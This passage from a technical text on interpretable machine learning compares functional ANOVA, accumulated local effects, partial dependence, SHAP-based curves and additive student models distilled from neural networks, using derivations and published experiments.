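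Hooker took up this problem in 2007, in *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables*, and demonstrated a solution on the California data. The paper's complaint about the usual diagnostics is that they can give far too much weight to the model's behaviour in regions of very low probability. The remedy is to weight the decomposition by $p(x)$, the density of the data. Its terms are the functions $f_u$, one for each set $u$ of inputs, that minimise

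$$\int \Big(F(x) - \sum_u f_u(x_u)\Big)^2 p(x)\,dx$$

subject to

$$\int f_u(x_u)\,h(x_v)\,p(x)\,dx = 0 \quad \text{for every proper subset } v \text{ of } u \text{ and every function } h \text{ of } x_v.$$

These side conditions are called hierarchical orthogonality. They require the interaction of latitude and longitude to be uncorrelated with every function of latitude alone and every function of longitude alone. In other words, $E[f_{12} \mid X_1 = x_1] = 0$ at every $x_1$, averaging only over the cases with that value, and likewise for $x_2$. The latitude and longitude curves may still be correlated with each other. SLDS LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general rule that two terms have to be orthogonal only if all the features of one also appear in the other. When the inputs are independent, the solution is the ordinary functional ANOVA.

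In the invented housing example, the sea has a weight of zero, so a sum of two curves fits the other three cells exactly, with the north 150 below the south and the west 200 above the east. The prediction for the sea does not affect either curve.

Estimation is harder than for independent inputs, because there is no longer a separate formula for each term. The latitude and longitude curves depend on each other, so the analyst has to solve for all the terms together, including high-dimensional functions that are not of interest, which statisticians call nuisance parameters. The density is also unknown. *functionalANOVA* (2019), the documentation of an implementation in the programming language R, describes a practical version that estimates the distribution of the features from the data, lays a grid over the features, and uses the estimated distribution to give each grid point its probability.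 Both the grid and the density estimate become difficult with many features. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues later returned to the California data with tree models in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*.

### Accumulated local effects

Another way to stay near the data is to move each record only a short distance. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, and published a final version with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. For two inputs the definition is

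$$ALE_1(x_1) = \int_{z_0}^{x_1} E\Big[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}(X_1,X_2)\,\Big|\,X_1 = z\Big]\,dz - \text{constant},$$

where $z_0$ lies just below the smallest observed value and the constant makes the curve average zero.

We divide the range of latitude into, say, 50 intervals with equal numbers of records. For each record, we predict the price twice, with latitude set first to the upper edge of its interval and then to the lower edge, leaving everything else unchanged. The average difference between the two predictions within an interval is the local effect there. Adding up the local effects from south to north gives the curve. A San Francisco record might move from 37.7° to 37.8°, but never to the latitude of San Diego. Since we compare each record only with itself, whatever longitude alone contributes cancels out.

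Apley tested this on 200 artificial records scattered closely around the line $x_2 = x_1$, with the response $x_1 + x_2^2$, and fitted a tree with 100 leaves. The correct curves are a straight line and a parabola, and the ALE curves were close to both. The partial dependence was much too high at $x_1$ near 0.2, because the tree's predictions were far too high for small $x_1$ combined with large $x_2$, where there were no training records. Apley then added noise to the response and fitted a small neural network to each of 50 new data sets. Every ALE curve was close to the truth, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

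ALE also needs less computation than partial dependence. A curve takes two predictions per record however many intervals there are, so the hour curve for the bicycle data would take 34,758 predictions instead of the 417,096 that partial dependence used. In Apley's example with census data on the incomes of 30,162 people, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. For a pair of features, the times were 15 seconds and 35 minutes. The two methods gave nearly identical plots in that example, so partial dependence isn't always misleading when features are correlated.

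The interaction plot in the same example can be misread as showing that long hours reduce 75-year-olds' chance of a high income, because it leaves out the main effect of working hours. For this age group, the interaction of age and working hours falls by 0.5 between 35 and 80 hours a week, but with the main effect added, the log-odds of a high income still rise by about 0.6.

Newer methods still build on ALE. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* bases its importance scores on it, partly because permutation scores and Shapley values take a lot of computation for complex models and large data sets.

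### Four curves for one product

Take $F = x_1x_2$, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation $r = 0.5$. Each method gives a different curve for $x_1$.

The partial dependence at $x_1 = a$ is $a$ times the mean of $X_2$. That mean is zero, so the curve is flat.

Among the cases with $X_1 = a$, $X_2$ averages $ra$, so the conditional mean of the product is $ra^2$. Subtracting the product's overall mean, $r$, gives $r(a^2-1)$, which is $0.5(a^2-1)$ when $r = 0.5$.

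The local effect of $x_1$ in ALE is the derivative of $x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_1$, which is $x_2$. Its average at $X_1 = z$ is $rz$. Accumulating this up to $a$ gives $ra^2/2$ plus a constant, and centring gives $\tfrac{r}{2}(a^2-1)$, or $0.25(a^2-1)$. Apley's paper prints $\rho(x_1^2-1)$ for this case, which is twice what its own definition gives. *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020) derives the ALE curve for a more general formula and confirms the factor of one half.

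The best additive fit consists of the two curves $g_1$ and $g_2$ that, together with the constant $r$, come closest to $F$ in mean squared error. Each curve has to be the best possible given the other, so

$$g_1(a) = E[F - r - g_2(X_2) \mid X_1 = a].$$

By symmetry we can try $g(x) = c(x^2-1)$ for both. At $X_1 = a$, the average of $X_2^2 - 1$ is $r^2(a^2-1)$. The equation becomes $c = r - cr^2$, hence

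$$c = \frac{r}{1+r^2} = \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 0.4.$$

All four curves have the form $c(x^2-1)$, so one calculation shows how well each pair reproduces the model. The variance of $F$ is $1 + r^2$, the variance of $x^2$ is 2, the covariance of $x_1^2$ with $x_2^2$ is $2r^2$, and that of $x_1x_2$ with either square is $2r$. The mean squared error is therefore

$$(1+r^2) - 8rc + 4c^2(1+r^2),$$

which for $r = 0.5$ is $1.25 - 4c + 5c^2$.

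| Method | Curve for $x_1$ at $r=0.5$ | Variance explained, $r=0.5$ | Variance explained, $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Conditional mean | $0.5(x_1^2-1)$ | 60% | 34% |
| ALE | $0.25(x_1^2-1)$ | 55% | 98% |
| Best additive fit | $0.4(x_1^2-1)$ | 64% | 99% |

The conditional mean does badly at a correlation of 0.9 because it counts the product of the two inputs nearly twice. When the inputs are almost equal, their product is almost $x_1^2$, and each curve includes nearly all of it. In the best fit, each curve includes about half.

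An additive student with flexible curves and unlimited records from this distribution would learn $0.4(x^2-1)$ for both inputs, because it is trained to minimise squared error. Its RMSE would be 0.67, compared with 1.12 for the flat curves of partial dependence. This agrees with experiments by Tan and colleagues, in which distilled curves were generally the most accurate additive explanations. The student also learns only from real records, so it never trains on the teacher's predictions for houses in the sea.

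Although the curve is accurate in this sense, it doesn't describe what happens when $x_1$ changes. Raising $x_1$ by one changes the prediction by $x_2$, which is as often negative as positive. The curve bends upwards because a large positive $x_1$ usually comes with a positive $x_2$, and a large negative one with a negative $x_2$. With $r = -0.5$ the same formula gives $-0.4(x_1^2-1)$, the same curve upside down. A flat curve hides this. Apley suggests that the quadratic ALE curve may reveal more than the flat one, but calls the debate largely academic because nobody should read the main effects without the interaction when it is strong.

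Grömping's example shows how far the curves can drift apart in a formula that also has ordinary linear effects. It is

$$F = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ averages 10, $x_2$ averages 50 and their correlation is −0.9. The partial dependence of $x_2$ rises by 0.5 per unit everywhere, whatever the correlation. The slope of the ALE curve is 0.86 at $x_2 = 40$ and 0.14 at $x_2 = 60$, because cases with a low $x_2$ tend to have a high $x_1$, which makes $x_2$ count for more. With a correlation of +0.9 these two slopes change places. The conditional mean has a slope of −1.66 at $x_2 = 50$, although a unit increase in $x_2$ raises the prediction of an average case by 0.5. Grömping rejects conditional-mean curves as a way of judging effects.

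The curves' dependence on the data matters most when comparing two groups. If the same formula holds in both populations but the inputs are correlated differently, the curves differ, which makes it look as if the outcome responds differently to the inputs. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) demonstrates this error in simple examples for both functional ANOVA and ALE. Anyone comparing northern and southern California, for example, should compute both sets of curves under one shared distribution.

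### An objection from the simplest sum

Apley makes a more basic objection to functional ANOVA with correlated inputs. Suppose the model is $F = x_1 + x_2$. The right curves are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both ALE and partial dependence return them. But if the inputs are correlated, so are these curves, and a decomposition that requires uncorrelated main effects can't return them.

Some methods require this. One removes the correlation by keeping $x_1$ and replacing $x_2$ with the part of it that $x_1$ does not predict. With $r = 0.5$, this rewrites the sum as $1.5x_1 + (x_2 - 0.5x_1)$ and assigns 75% of the variance to the first input and 25% to the second. If we start with $x_2$ instead, the percentages swap, even though the formula is symmetric in the two inputs.

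The objection does not apply to Hooker's decomposition, because hierarchical orthogonality requires a term to be orthogonal only to the terms nested within it. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is nested within the other, so their curves need not be orthogonal. The curves $x_1$ and $x_2$, with an interaction of zero, satisfy every condition and leave no error, so they are the solution. Apley notes, in describing the method, that its components need not be uncorrelated in general.

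Other parts of the criticism are harder to answer. Estimating a density in many dimensions is difficult, and solving for all the terms at once takes much more work than computing ALE curves one by one. Apley also mentions pretending that the inputs are independent, which keeps direct and indirect effects separate but again brings in impossible combinations of inputs, such as houses in the sea.

### When the decomposition exists and is unique

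The curves mean little if several different sets satisfy the conditions equally well. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that there is exactly one decomposition if the density satisfies

$$p(x) \ge M\,p_u(x_u)\,p_{-u}(x_{-u})$$

for some fixed $M > 0$ and every way of dividing the inputs into two groups, $u$ and the rest. No combination may be rarer than a fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. It is enough for the density to lie between two positive constants.

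This condition is strict enough to exclude both the California coordinates, where some combinations are impossible, and the product example above. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -3$, the density of two normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5 is about one seven-thousandth of what it would be under independence, and the fraction shrinks towards zero further out in the same direction. The product still has a unique decomposition, because with two inputs it is enough that correlations between functions of one and functions of the other stay below some limit less than 1. For normal inputs, the largest possible correlation is $|r|$, here 0.5.

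Since main effects may be correlated, their variances no longer add up to the total. Chastaing and colleagues repair the accounting by adding covariances to the importance scores. For two inputs,

$$S_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_1) + \mathrm{Cov}(f_1,f_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}, \qquad S_{12} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_{12})}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}.$$

In the product example, each main effect has a variance of 0.32 and their covariance is 0.08, so each input's score is (0.32 + 0.08)/1.25 = 0.32 and the interaction's is 0.36. The scores always sum to 1, but they can be negative, which makes them difficult to interpret as shares of the variance. For $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ with a correlation of −0.8, they are 1.33 and −0.33.

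Chastaing and colleagues estimate the two curves by alternating between them. They compute the conditional mean of the output given $x_1$, subtract that curve from the output, compute the conditional mean of the remainder given $x_2$, and so on until the curves settle. For the product, the successive coefficients are 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, approaching 0.4. The conditional-mean curve is therefore the first step towards the best additive fit, before any correction for the other input. With real samples, they estimate the conditional means by local polynomial regression, and the interaction is what remains after subtracting both final curves.

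The paper tests this on $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with correlated inputs, in 50 simulations of 1,000 observations each. The average scores were 0.42 and 0.41 for the inputs and 0.17 for the interaction. The ordinary formulas for independent inputs gave scores that added up to 1.7. Chastaing and colleagues compare their estimates with supposedly exact values of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, and attribute the gap in the interaction to estimation error. But those values count the whole centred product as interaction, which violates the paper's own conditions, because a product of correlated inputs has main effects. Once each input also has a quadratic curve, the interaction's share drops to 0.17, matching the simulation average, so the estimates were more accurate than the values they were compared with.

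In 2023 Marouane Il Idrissi and colleagues proved that the decomposition exists and is unique under two conditions, which allow unbounded inputs. The first is that if two groups of inputs each determine some quantity exactly, the inputs they share must determine it too. A data set that contains the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit breaks this rule. The second condition limits how strongly functions of different groups can be correlated. They worked out the decomposition by hand for functions of two yes-or-no inputs, a much simpler case than a model with eight features.

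Two papers from 2026 give explicit building blocks for the terms. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers categorical inputs. Two inputs with two categories each form a two-by-two table, and the building block of their interaction is +1 or −1 divided by the probability of the cell, with the signs arranged like a chessboard. When we average over the data, each cell's probability cancels the division, so the +1 and −1 in every row and column add up to zero, as hierarchical orthogonality requires. The coefficients of the building blocks follow from a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly for up to roughly 10,000 combinations of categories, but twenty yes-or-no inputs already have more than a million.

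Ferrere and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if every combination occurs, but they also apply the method to data with gaps, where the cancellation can fail. In the housing table, the interaction's building block is 2.5 in the north-west, −5 in the north-east and 2.5 in the south-east. It averages 1 instead of 0 because the sea contributes nothing. The constant and the two curves fit the three populated cells without the interaction, and Ferrere and colleagues prefer low-order terms when there is a choice. If the data has $r$ different rows, $r$ building blocks are enough to reproduce the model exactly, and more than one selection works. In the paper's experiments, main effects and pairs were often enough for a good reconstruction. One application explains a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 black-or-white pixels. For an image of an 8, the pixels that close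 the loops on the left count against the answer "3".

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to continuous inputs. Each building block is now a product of Legendre polynomials (standard curves that average zero between −1 and 1) divided by the joint density of its inputs, which again cancels the weighting. These blocks form a Riesz basis, so every function has a single set of coefficients, and a small change in the function changes them only slightly. An analyst can therefore estimate the terms by ordinary least squares from the model's predictions on a sample, without access to the model's internals. An earlier estimator, TreeHFD, works only for tree ensembles.

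In Ferrere and colleagues' experiments, main effects and pairwise effects often captured most of the variance in the predictions, and the main effects broadly agreed with SHAP. They leave open how many polynomials to use and how quickly the estimates improve with more records. Their proof also requires the density of the inputs to stay above some positive level throughout a rectangular box. California housing data do not meet this condition, because any box that contains both San Francisco and San Diego also contains part of the Pacific, where there are no houses.

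## Neural networks trained on formulas whose curves are known

An analyst who makes up a formula can choose independent inputs and knows the correct curves before fitting anything. Tan and colleagues tested their method on two such formulas. They trained neural networks on data from each formula, trained additive student models to imitate the networks, and compared the students' curves with the formula's. Their paper has an early version from 2018, *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, and a final version from 2023, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. The two versions differ slightly in their experiments and figures.

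### Fitting the two students

The student fits its curves to the teacher's outputs for a table of records by minimising the mean squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The records can be new ones or the teacher's training data without the labels. If the teacher is a classifier, the student fits log-odds rather than probabilities, because log-odds, like a sum of curves, can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

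SAT builds each curve out of many small trees. It uses cyclic gradient boosting, which takes the features one at a time and improves each curve a little before moving on to the next. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) set out this algorithm in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* for models fitted to true labels. With a teacher's outputs in place of the labels, it runs as follows:

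```
label every record t with the teacher's output: y[t] = F(x[t])
set h0 to the average of y, and every curve h1 ... hp to zero
repeat M times:
    for each feature i from 1 to p:
        r[t] = y[t] - h0 - h1(x1[t]) - ... - hp(xp[t])
        draw 100 resamples of the records
        on each resample, fit a small tree that predicts r from feature i
        S = the average of the 100 trees
        add S to hi
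centre every curve and move its average into h0
```

The four bicycle predictions from the first section show how this loop deals with an interaction. They were 480 at 8 a.m. and 120 at 1 p.m. on a working day, and 200 and 400 at the same hours on a day off. Subtracting the constant, 300, leaves remainders of 180, −180, −100 and 100. The hour tree predicts the average remainder for each hour, +40 at 8 a.m. and −40 at 1 p.m., which changes the remainders to 140, −140, −140 and 140. These average zero on working days and zero on days off, so the working-day tree adds nothing and further rounds change nothing. The student is already the best additive approximation.

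Lou and colleagues found that trees with two to four leaves worked best in most of their tests. A version that chose the number of leaves automatically had about 5% lower loss than spline models, averaged over their data sets. To set the number of rounds, they held out a fifth of the training data and ran the loop until the error on that fifth stopped improving. They repeated this for each of the other four fifths, averaged the five round counts and retrained on all the data. Bagging can also be done outside the loop, by repeating the whole fit on each resample.

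SAS uses cubic splines and solves for all the curves together. It adds a penalty for bending to the squared error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^t)-h_0-\sum_{i=1}^{p}h_i(x_i^t)\Big)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_i\int h_i''(z)^2\,dz.$$

Each curve is a weighted sum of fixed cubic building blocks, so once the smoothing parameters $\lambda_i$ are set, finding the weights is an ordinary regression problem with a penalty.

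```
label every record t with the teacher's output: y[t] = F(x[t])
for each feature i, choose cubic building blocks b_i1 ... b_iK
write the curve hi as w_i1*b_i1 + ... + w_iK*b_iK
for each candidate set of smoothing parameters:
    find h0 and all the weights w by penalised least squares
    score the result on records left out of the fit
keep the smoothing parameters with the best score
refit on all records and centre the curves
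```

### A formula without interactions

The first test formula is a sum of functions of single inputs:

$$\begin{aligned}F_1(x)={}&3x_1+x_2^3+x_8^4+2\cos(\pi x_8)+\max(0,x_7)\\&+\sqrt{2|x_7|}+x_6\log|x_6|+\frac{1}{2+|x_5|}+e^{-2x_4^2}-\pi^{x_3}.\end{aligned}$$

The ten inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The last two, $x_9$ and $x_{10}$, do not appear in the formula and serve as noise. Tan and colleagues drew 50,000 samples, with outputs ranging from −6.62 to 8.65. The formula implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 for the output.

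Tan and colleagues trained two networks on these samples. The large one has two hidden layers of 512 units each and, for ten inputs, 268,801 parameters. The small one has a single hidden layer of eight units and 97 parameters. They chose the large design because networks with three or four hidden layers fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new data. They included the small network because it would be a poor model.

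An additive model trained directly on the data had an RMSE of 0.02, close to perfect. The formula was harder for the networks to learn because every unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all ten inputs. This mixes features that the formula keeps separate, so the network has to learn to cancel the mixing. The table gives the RMSE of the networks and of their additive explanations. The first three rows come from the 2023 text and the last two from the 2018 text.

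| Comparison | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the formula | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| SAT student with the formula | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Partial dependence with the formula | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| SAT student with its network | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| SAS student with its network | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The direct fit has the same form as the SAT students, and Tan and colleagues trained it by the same protocol, so the students could also have represented the correct curves almost perfectly. If their curves described the data, both students would have scored about 0.02. Instead, each student's error is about as large as its own network's. The two sets of curves also differ. The large network's student mostly follows the formula but misses some of the more complicated parts, while the small network's student captures only the rough outline. The errors in the curves must therefore come from the networks.

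The SAT and SAS curves for the same network are almost identical, so the errors do not depend on whether the student uses trees or splines. Both kinds of student also give the noise feature $x_9$ a curve that stays close to zero.

The large network's student is slightly more accurate than the network, at 0.12 against 0.14. Since the formula has no interactions, any interaction in the network is a mistake, and an additive student leaves it out. With independent inputs, that mistake is uncorrelated with the errors in the curves, so the squares should add up:

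$$0.12^2+0.08^2=0.0208\approx0.14^2.$$

They do, within rounding. Roughly a third of the large network's squared error comes from interactions that the formula does not contain, and the rest is error in the curves. For the small network, which had an RMSE of 0.48 in the 2018 experiment, the same calculation gives $\sqrt{0.48^2-0.14^2}=0.46$, which matches the student's score in the 2023 text. The student therefore makes a network look a little better than it is, and someone who checked only the large network's curves would miss that third of its squared error.

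### Predicting where the network errs

If the curves describe the network, they should show where it makes mistakes. Tan and colleagues tested this in 2018. They found values at which the large network's curves departed from the formula, such as 0 for $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_7$ and 0.3 for $x_6$. The formula changes abruptly at several of these values. For example, $\sqrt{2|x_7|}$ has a sharp point at zero. The network's RMSE was 0.17 on test points with such values, compared with 0.14 over all test points.

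For the small network, they instead chose points where its curves agreed with the formula. Its RMSE at those points was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small. One reason they are small is that a curve can only reveal errors that depend on a single feature, and the errors of several curves can cancel at a given point. The test also requires the true curves, which nobody has for real data. An analyst can instead look for feature values at which a curve seems implausible and check the network's predictions against the labels for records with those values.

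*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) draws a similar distinction between explaining a network and explaining data, using linear student models. On a data set of medical insurance costs, a linear student reproduced 92% of the variance in a network's predictions, but it predicted costs less accurately than a linear model trained on the data ($R^2$ of 0.67 versus 0.78). The network's own $R^2$ against the true costs was 0.87.

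That gap is surprisingly large, however. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same records, the student's extra error, 0.11 of the variance, must come from a linear trend in the network's errors. The network's entire error is only 0.13 of the variance, so most of that error would have to be linear, the easiest kind for a network to correct. Some of the gap may come from how the models were fitted or tested. The results for $F_1$ are stronger evidence because the true function is known and the direct fit rules out a weak student.

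Another of Eshbaugh's examples shows why the students need flexible curves. The target is $x\sin x$ plus noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. A network reached an $R^2$ of 0.98, but the linear student reproduced none of the network's variance because the function is symmetric about zero, which makes the best straight line flat. There is only one input, so there are no interactions, and a spline or a sum of trees could follow the network closely.

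### How a student absorbs interactions

The second formula adds three interactions to the first:

$$F_2(x)=F_1(x)+x_1x_2+|x_3|^{2|x_4|}+\sec(x_3x_5x_6),$$

where sec is the secant, 1 divided by the cosine. The large network had an RMSE of 0.21 on this formula. Its SAT and SAS students both differed from it by 0.35, more than four times as much as on $F_1$. But the extra terms did not affect all the curves. The curve of $x_8$, which takes part in no interaction, was still correct, and so was the curve of $x_2$, which does take part in one. The curves of $x_4$ and $x_6$ changed shape.

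We can see why by averaging each new term over its other inputs. The term $x_1x_2$ averages zero at any fixed value of either input, like the product in the two-input formula on the range from −1 to 1, so the curves of $x_1$ and $x_2$ remain $3x_1$ and $x_2^3$. The product still changes individual predictions. At $x_2=0.5$, the terms containing $x_2$ add up to 0.625 if $x_1=1$ and to −0.375 if $x_1=-1$, while the curve of $x_2$ gives 0.125 in both cases.

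The term $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$ is never negative, so nothing cancels. At a fixed $x_4$, its average is

$$E\big[|X_3|^{2|x_4|}\big]=\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}|s|^{2|x_4|}\,ds=\int_0^1 s^{2|x_4|}\,ds=\frac{1}{2|x_4|+1}.$$

This average is 1 at $x_4=0$, where the exponent is zero and the term equals 1 for almost every $x_3$. It drops to 1/3 at $x_4=\pm1$, where the term is $x_3^2$. The student adds the resulting sharp peak to the bump $e^{-2x_4^2}$. Before centring, the curve of $x_4$ therefore falls from 2 in the middle to 0.47 at the edges, compared with 1 to 0.14 without the interaction.

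The same term changes the curve of $x_3$ by adding

$$\int_0^1|x_3|^{2t}\,dt=\frac{x_3^2-1}{2\log|x_3|},$$

which rises from 0 in the middle to 1 at the edges. The secant term has a smaller effect. It raises the edges of the curves of $x_3$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ by about 0.07 each. For $x_5$ this is noticeable, because its own term, $1/(2+|x_5|)$, falls by only 0.17 from the middle to the edge. In the 2023 experiment, the changes were clearest for $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$.

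Calculating variances shows how much of each interaction the curves can absorb:

| Term | Variance | Absorbed by the curves | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| $\lvert x_3\rvert^{2\lvert x_4\rvert}$ | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.007 |
| $\sec(x_3x_5x_6)$ | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The curves account for about 93% of the second term's variance and none of the first's, even though both terms are interactions of two inputs and have similar variances. The unexplained variance totals 0.119, so even a perfect additive student of $F_2$ would have an RMSE of about 0.35. The real students had that RMSE against the network, so they were about as faithful as additive students can be. Most of their error is the missing product $x_1x_2$, which is only about 2% of the total variance because the terms of $F_1$ are much larger.

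A reader cannot tell from the curves alone which parts come from an interaction. If we replaced $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$ in the formula with the two curves it contributes to $x_3$ and $x_4$, an ideal student would learn exactly the same curves, although $x_3$ and $x_4$ would no longer interact. The rise in the fidelity score from 0.08 to 0.35 between the two formulas is a sign that interactions are present, but it does not show which features are involved.

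### Two meanings of "main effect"

Tan and colleagues use the term *main effect* differently from functional ANOVA. For $x_4$ they call the bare algebraic term, $e^{-2x_4^2}$, the main effect. They call the sum

$$e^{-2x_4^2}+\frac{1}{2|x_4|+1}$$

the total effect. In functional ANOVA, this sum is the main effect, apart from a constant that makes it average zero. Readers who compare the paper's plots with a functional ANOVA could therefore conclude that the students had failed to recover the main effects, when in fact they had recovered the main effects as functional ANOVA defines them.

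The paper's total effect also differs from a total Sobol index. The total index of $x_2$ includes the variance of $x_1x_2$, which is 1/9, but the total-effect curve of $x_2$ is still the bare term $x_2^3$ because it adds the interaction's average, which is zero.

The algebraic definition has the disadvantage that it depends on how someone writes the formula. We can rewrite the product as

$$x_1x_2=(x_1-1)(x_2-1)+x_1+x_2-1$$

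without changing any value. The bare term for $x_2$ is then $x_2^3+x_2$ instead of $x_2^3$. The functional ANOVA main effect remains $x_2^3$ however we arrange the terms. A trained network also has no written formula from which to read off the bare terms, so a student that sees only its outputs has no way to recover them.

### Curves made from local explanations

Tan and colleagues compared their students with partial dependence and with two sets of curves that they built from local explanations. The first is gSHAP, short for global SHAP. To draw its curve for a feature, we compute the SHAP values for every record, collect the records that have the same value $z$ of the feature, and average their SHAP values for it:

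$$gSHAP_i(z)=\text{average of }\phi_i(x^t)\text{ over records with }x_i^t=z.$$

The second, gGRAD, uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. It multiplies this rate by the value of the input and averages in the same way:

$$gGRAD_i(z)=\text{average of }\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x^t)\,x_i^t\text{ over records with }x_i^t=z.$$

The constant in gGRAD is the prediction when every input is zero. gGRAD is based on a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a function with a straight line, and on "gradient times input", a method for highlighting the pixels that matter in an image.

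With continuous inputs, hardly any two records have exactly the same value, so an analyst has to group records with similar values. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) builds similar SHAP curves by dividing each feature into 20 intervals with equal numbers of records, averaging the SHAP values in each interval and connecting the averages with straight lines.

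### Why three of the methods should agree

Since SHAP divides an interaction between two features equally, one might expect the gSHAP curve of $x_4$ to contain only half of $1/(2|x_4|+1)$. In fact it contains all of it. Write $g(x_3,x_4)$ for the interaction term $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$. SHAP considers both orders in which the two features could become known and averages the contribution of $x_4$ over them:

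$$\phi_4=\tfrac12\big(E[g(X_3,x_4)]-E[g(X_3,X_4)]\big)+\tfrac12\big(g(x_3,x_4)-E[g(x_3,X_4)]\big).$$

When we average over all records with the same $x_4$, the second bracket becomes equal to the first, because $x_3$ has the same distribution at every value of $x_4$. The two halves add up to

$$E[g(X_3,x_4)]-E[g(X_3,X_4)]=\frac{1}{2|x_4|+1}-0.55,$$

which is the same addition that the student makes, after centring.

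The argument works for any number of features. A feature's SHAP value is its own curve plus half of every pair term that includes it, a third of every triple term and so on. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that these are the functional ANOVA terms when inputs are independent. Each interaction term then averages zero over the other inputs, so the average SHAP value at a fixed $x_i$ is the main effect $f_i$. Centred partial dependence also equals $f_i$ under independence, as the section on the two-input formula showed, and so does the curve of an ideal student trained by least squares. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* writes partial dependence as the main effect plus the average of each interaction. The averaged SHAP curve is the same sum with the interactions weighted by one half, one third and so on, so the two curves are equal when those averages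 are zero.

The inputs to the second formula are independent, so the network has one best additive approximation, and partial dependence, gSHAP and the student all estimate it. Any difference between their curves is estimation error, and the curve with the smallest error against the network is the best. For this experiment, Tan and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the methods distribute interactions slightly differently, that all these allocations are valid and that it is impossible to say which is better. Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreements between explanation methods to how the methods treat interactions and how they treat dependence between features. Here averaging removes the first source of disagreement, and independence removes the second.

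The differences that Tan and colleagues saw do look like estimation error. All the curves had similar shapes, but those of SAT and gSHAP were less smooth than partial dependence. SAT's curves have steps because it uses trees. The gSHAP curves are noisy because each point uses only the records with that particular value. At $x_2=1$, for example, the product $x_1x_2$ contributes $x_1/2$ to the SHAP value, and this contribution has a standard deviation of 0.29. An average over 100 such records would be off by about 0.03. Partial dependence would average $x_1$ over all 50,000 records at the same point, with an error of about 0.003.

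gGRAD does not belong in this group, because it estimates a different curve. With independent inputs, the average gradient at $x_i=z$ is the slope of the main effect, so gGRAD approaches

$$z\,f_i'(z).$$

For $3x_1$ this gives $3x_1$, which is correct. For $x_2^3$ it gives $3x_2^3$, three times the correct height, and for $\sqrt{2|x_7|}$ it gives half the correct height. The bump $e^{-2x_4^2}$ becomes $-4x_4^2e^{-2x_4^2}$, which is zero in the middle, falls to −0.74 near $x_4=\pm0.7$ and rises to −0.54 at the edges. The real curve falls all the way from the middle to the edges. More records would not fix these errors, because the method is right only for straight lines. Accumulating the average slopes along the feature, as ALE does, would give the correct curves up to a constant.

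### Tests of the agreement in other models

Selbæk and Hammer test how closely partial dependence and averaged SHAP values agree in practice. For each record in new data, they add up the heights of the curves at its feature values and compare the total with the model's prediction, without training a student. Their artificial data have 2,000 records and eight independent inputs, and interactions account for between 0 and 75% of the variance. The interactions are products such as $x_1x_2$ of inputs that average zero, so they do not affect the curves. The models are random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines.

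In the five designs with independent inputs, the $R^2$ of the SHAP curves was on average only 0.005 lower than that of partial dependence, but it was lower in all five. This is expected if averaging SHAP values adds noise to an estimate of the same curves.

Selbæk and Hammer also multiplied each partial dependence curve by its own coefficient and chose the coefficients by least squares. If the curves are already the best possible, every coefficient should be 1 and refitting should not help. With independent inputs, refitting changed $R^2$ by at most 0.4% for boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. It reduced $R^2$ by 1.5% to 4.1% for random forests, so some kinds of model should be expected to show a change even when the inputs are independent. A clear gain is a sign that the inputs are dependent, and checking for it takes only one extra regression.

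A student's fidelity can also help to judge local explanations. Enouen and Liu (2025) argue in *InstaSHAP* that users can generally trust SHAP values for a data set if an additive model can easily reproduce the black box's predictions, and should be wary if it cannot. The second formula shows a limit of this rule. An additive student reproduces about 98% of the variance there, but the SHAP values of $x_2$ still combine its own effect with half of a product that no curve displays. At $x_1=-0.25$ and $x_2=0.5$, its own effect is 0.125 and its half of the product is −0.0625, so its SHAP value is 0.0625, half of its own effect.

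The agreement between the three methods depends on the inputs being independent. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, SHAP curves had an average $R^2$ 0.096 higher than partial dependence curves on 13 real data sets, where the inputs are correlated.

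## Neural networks on five real data sets

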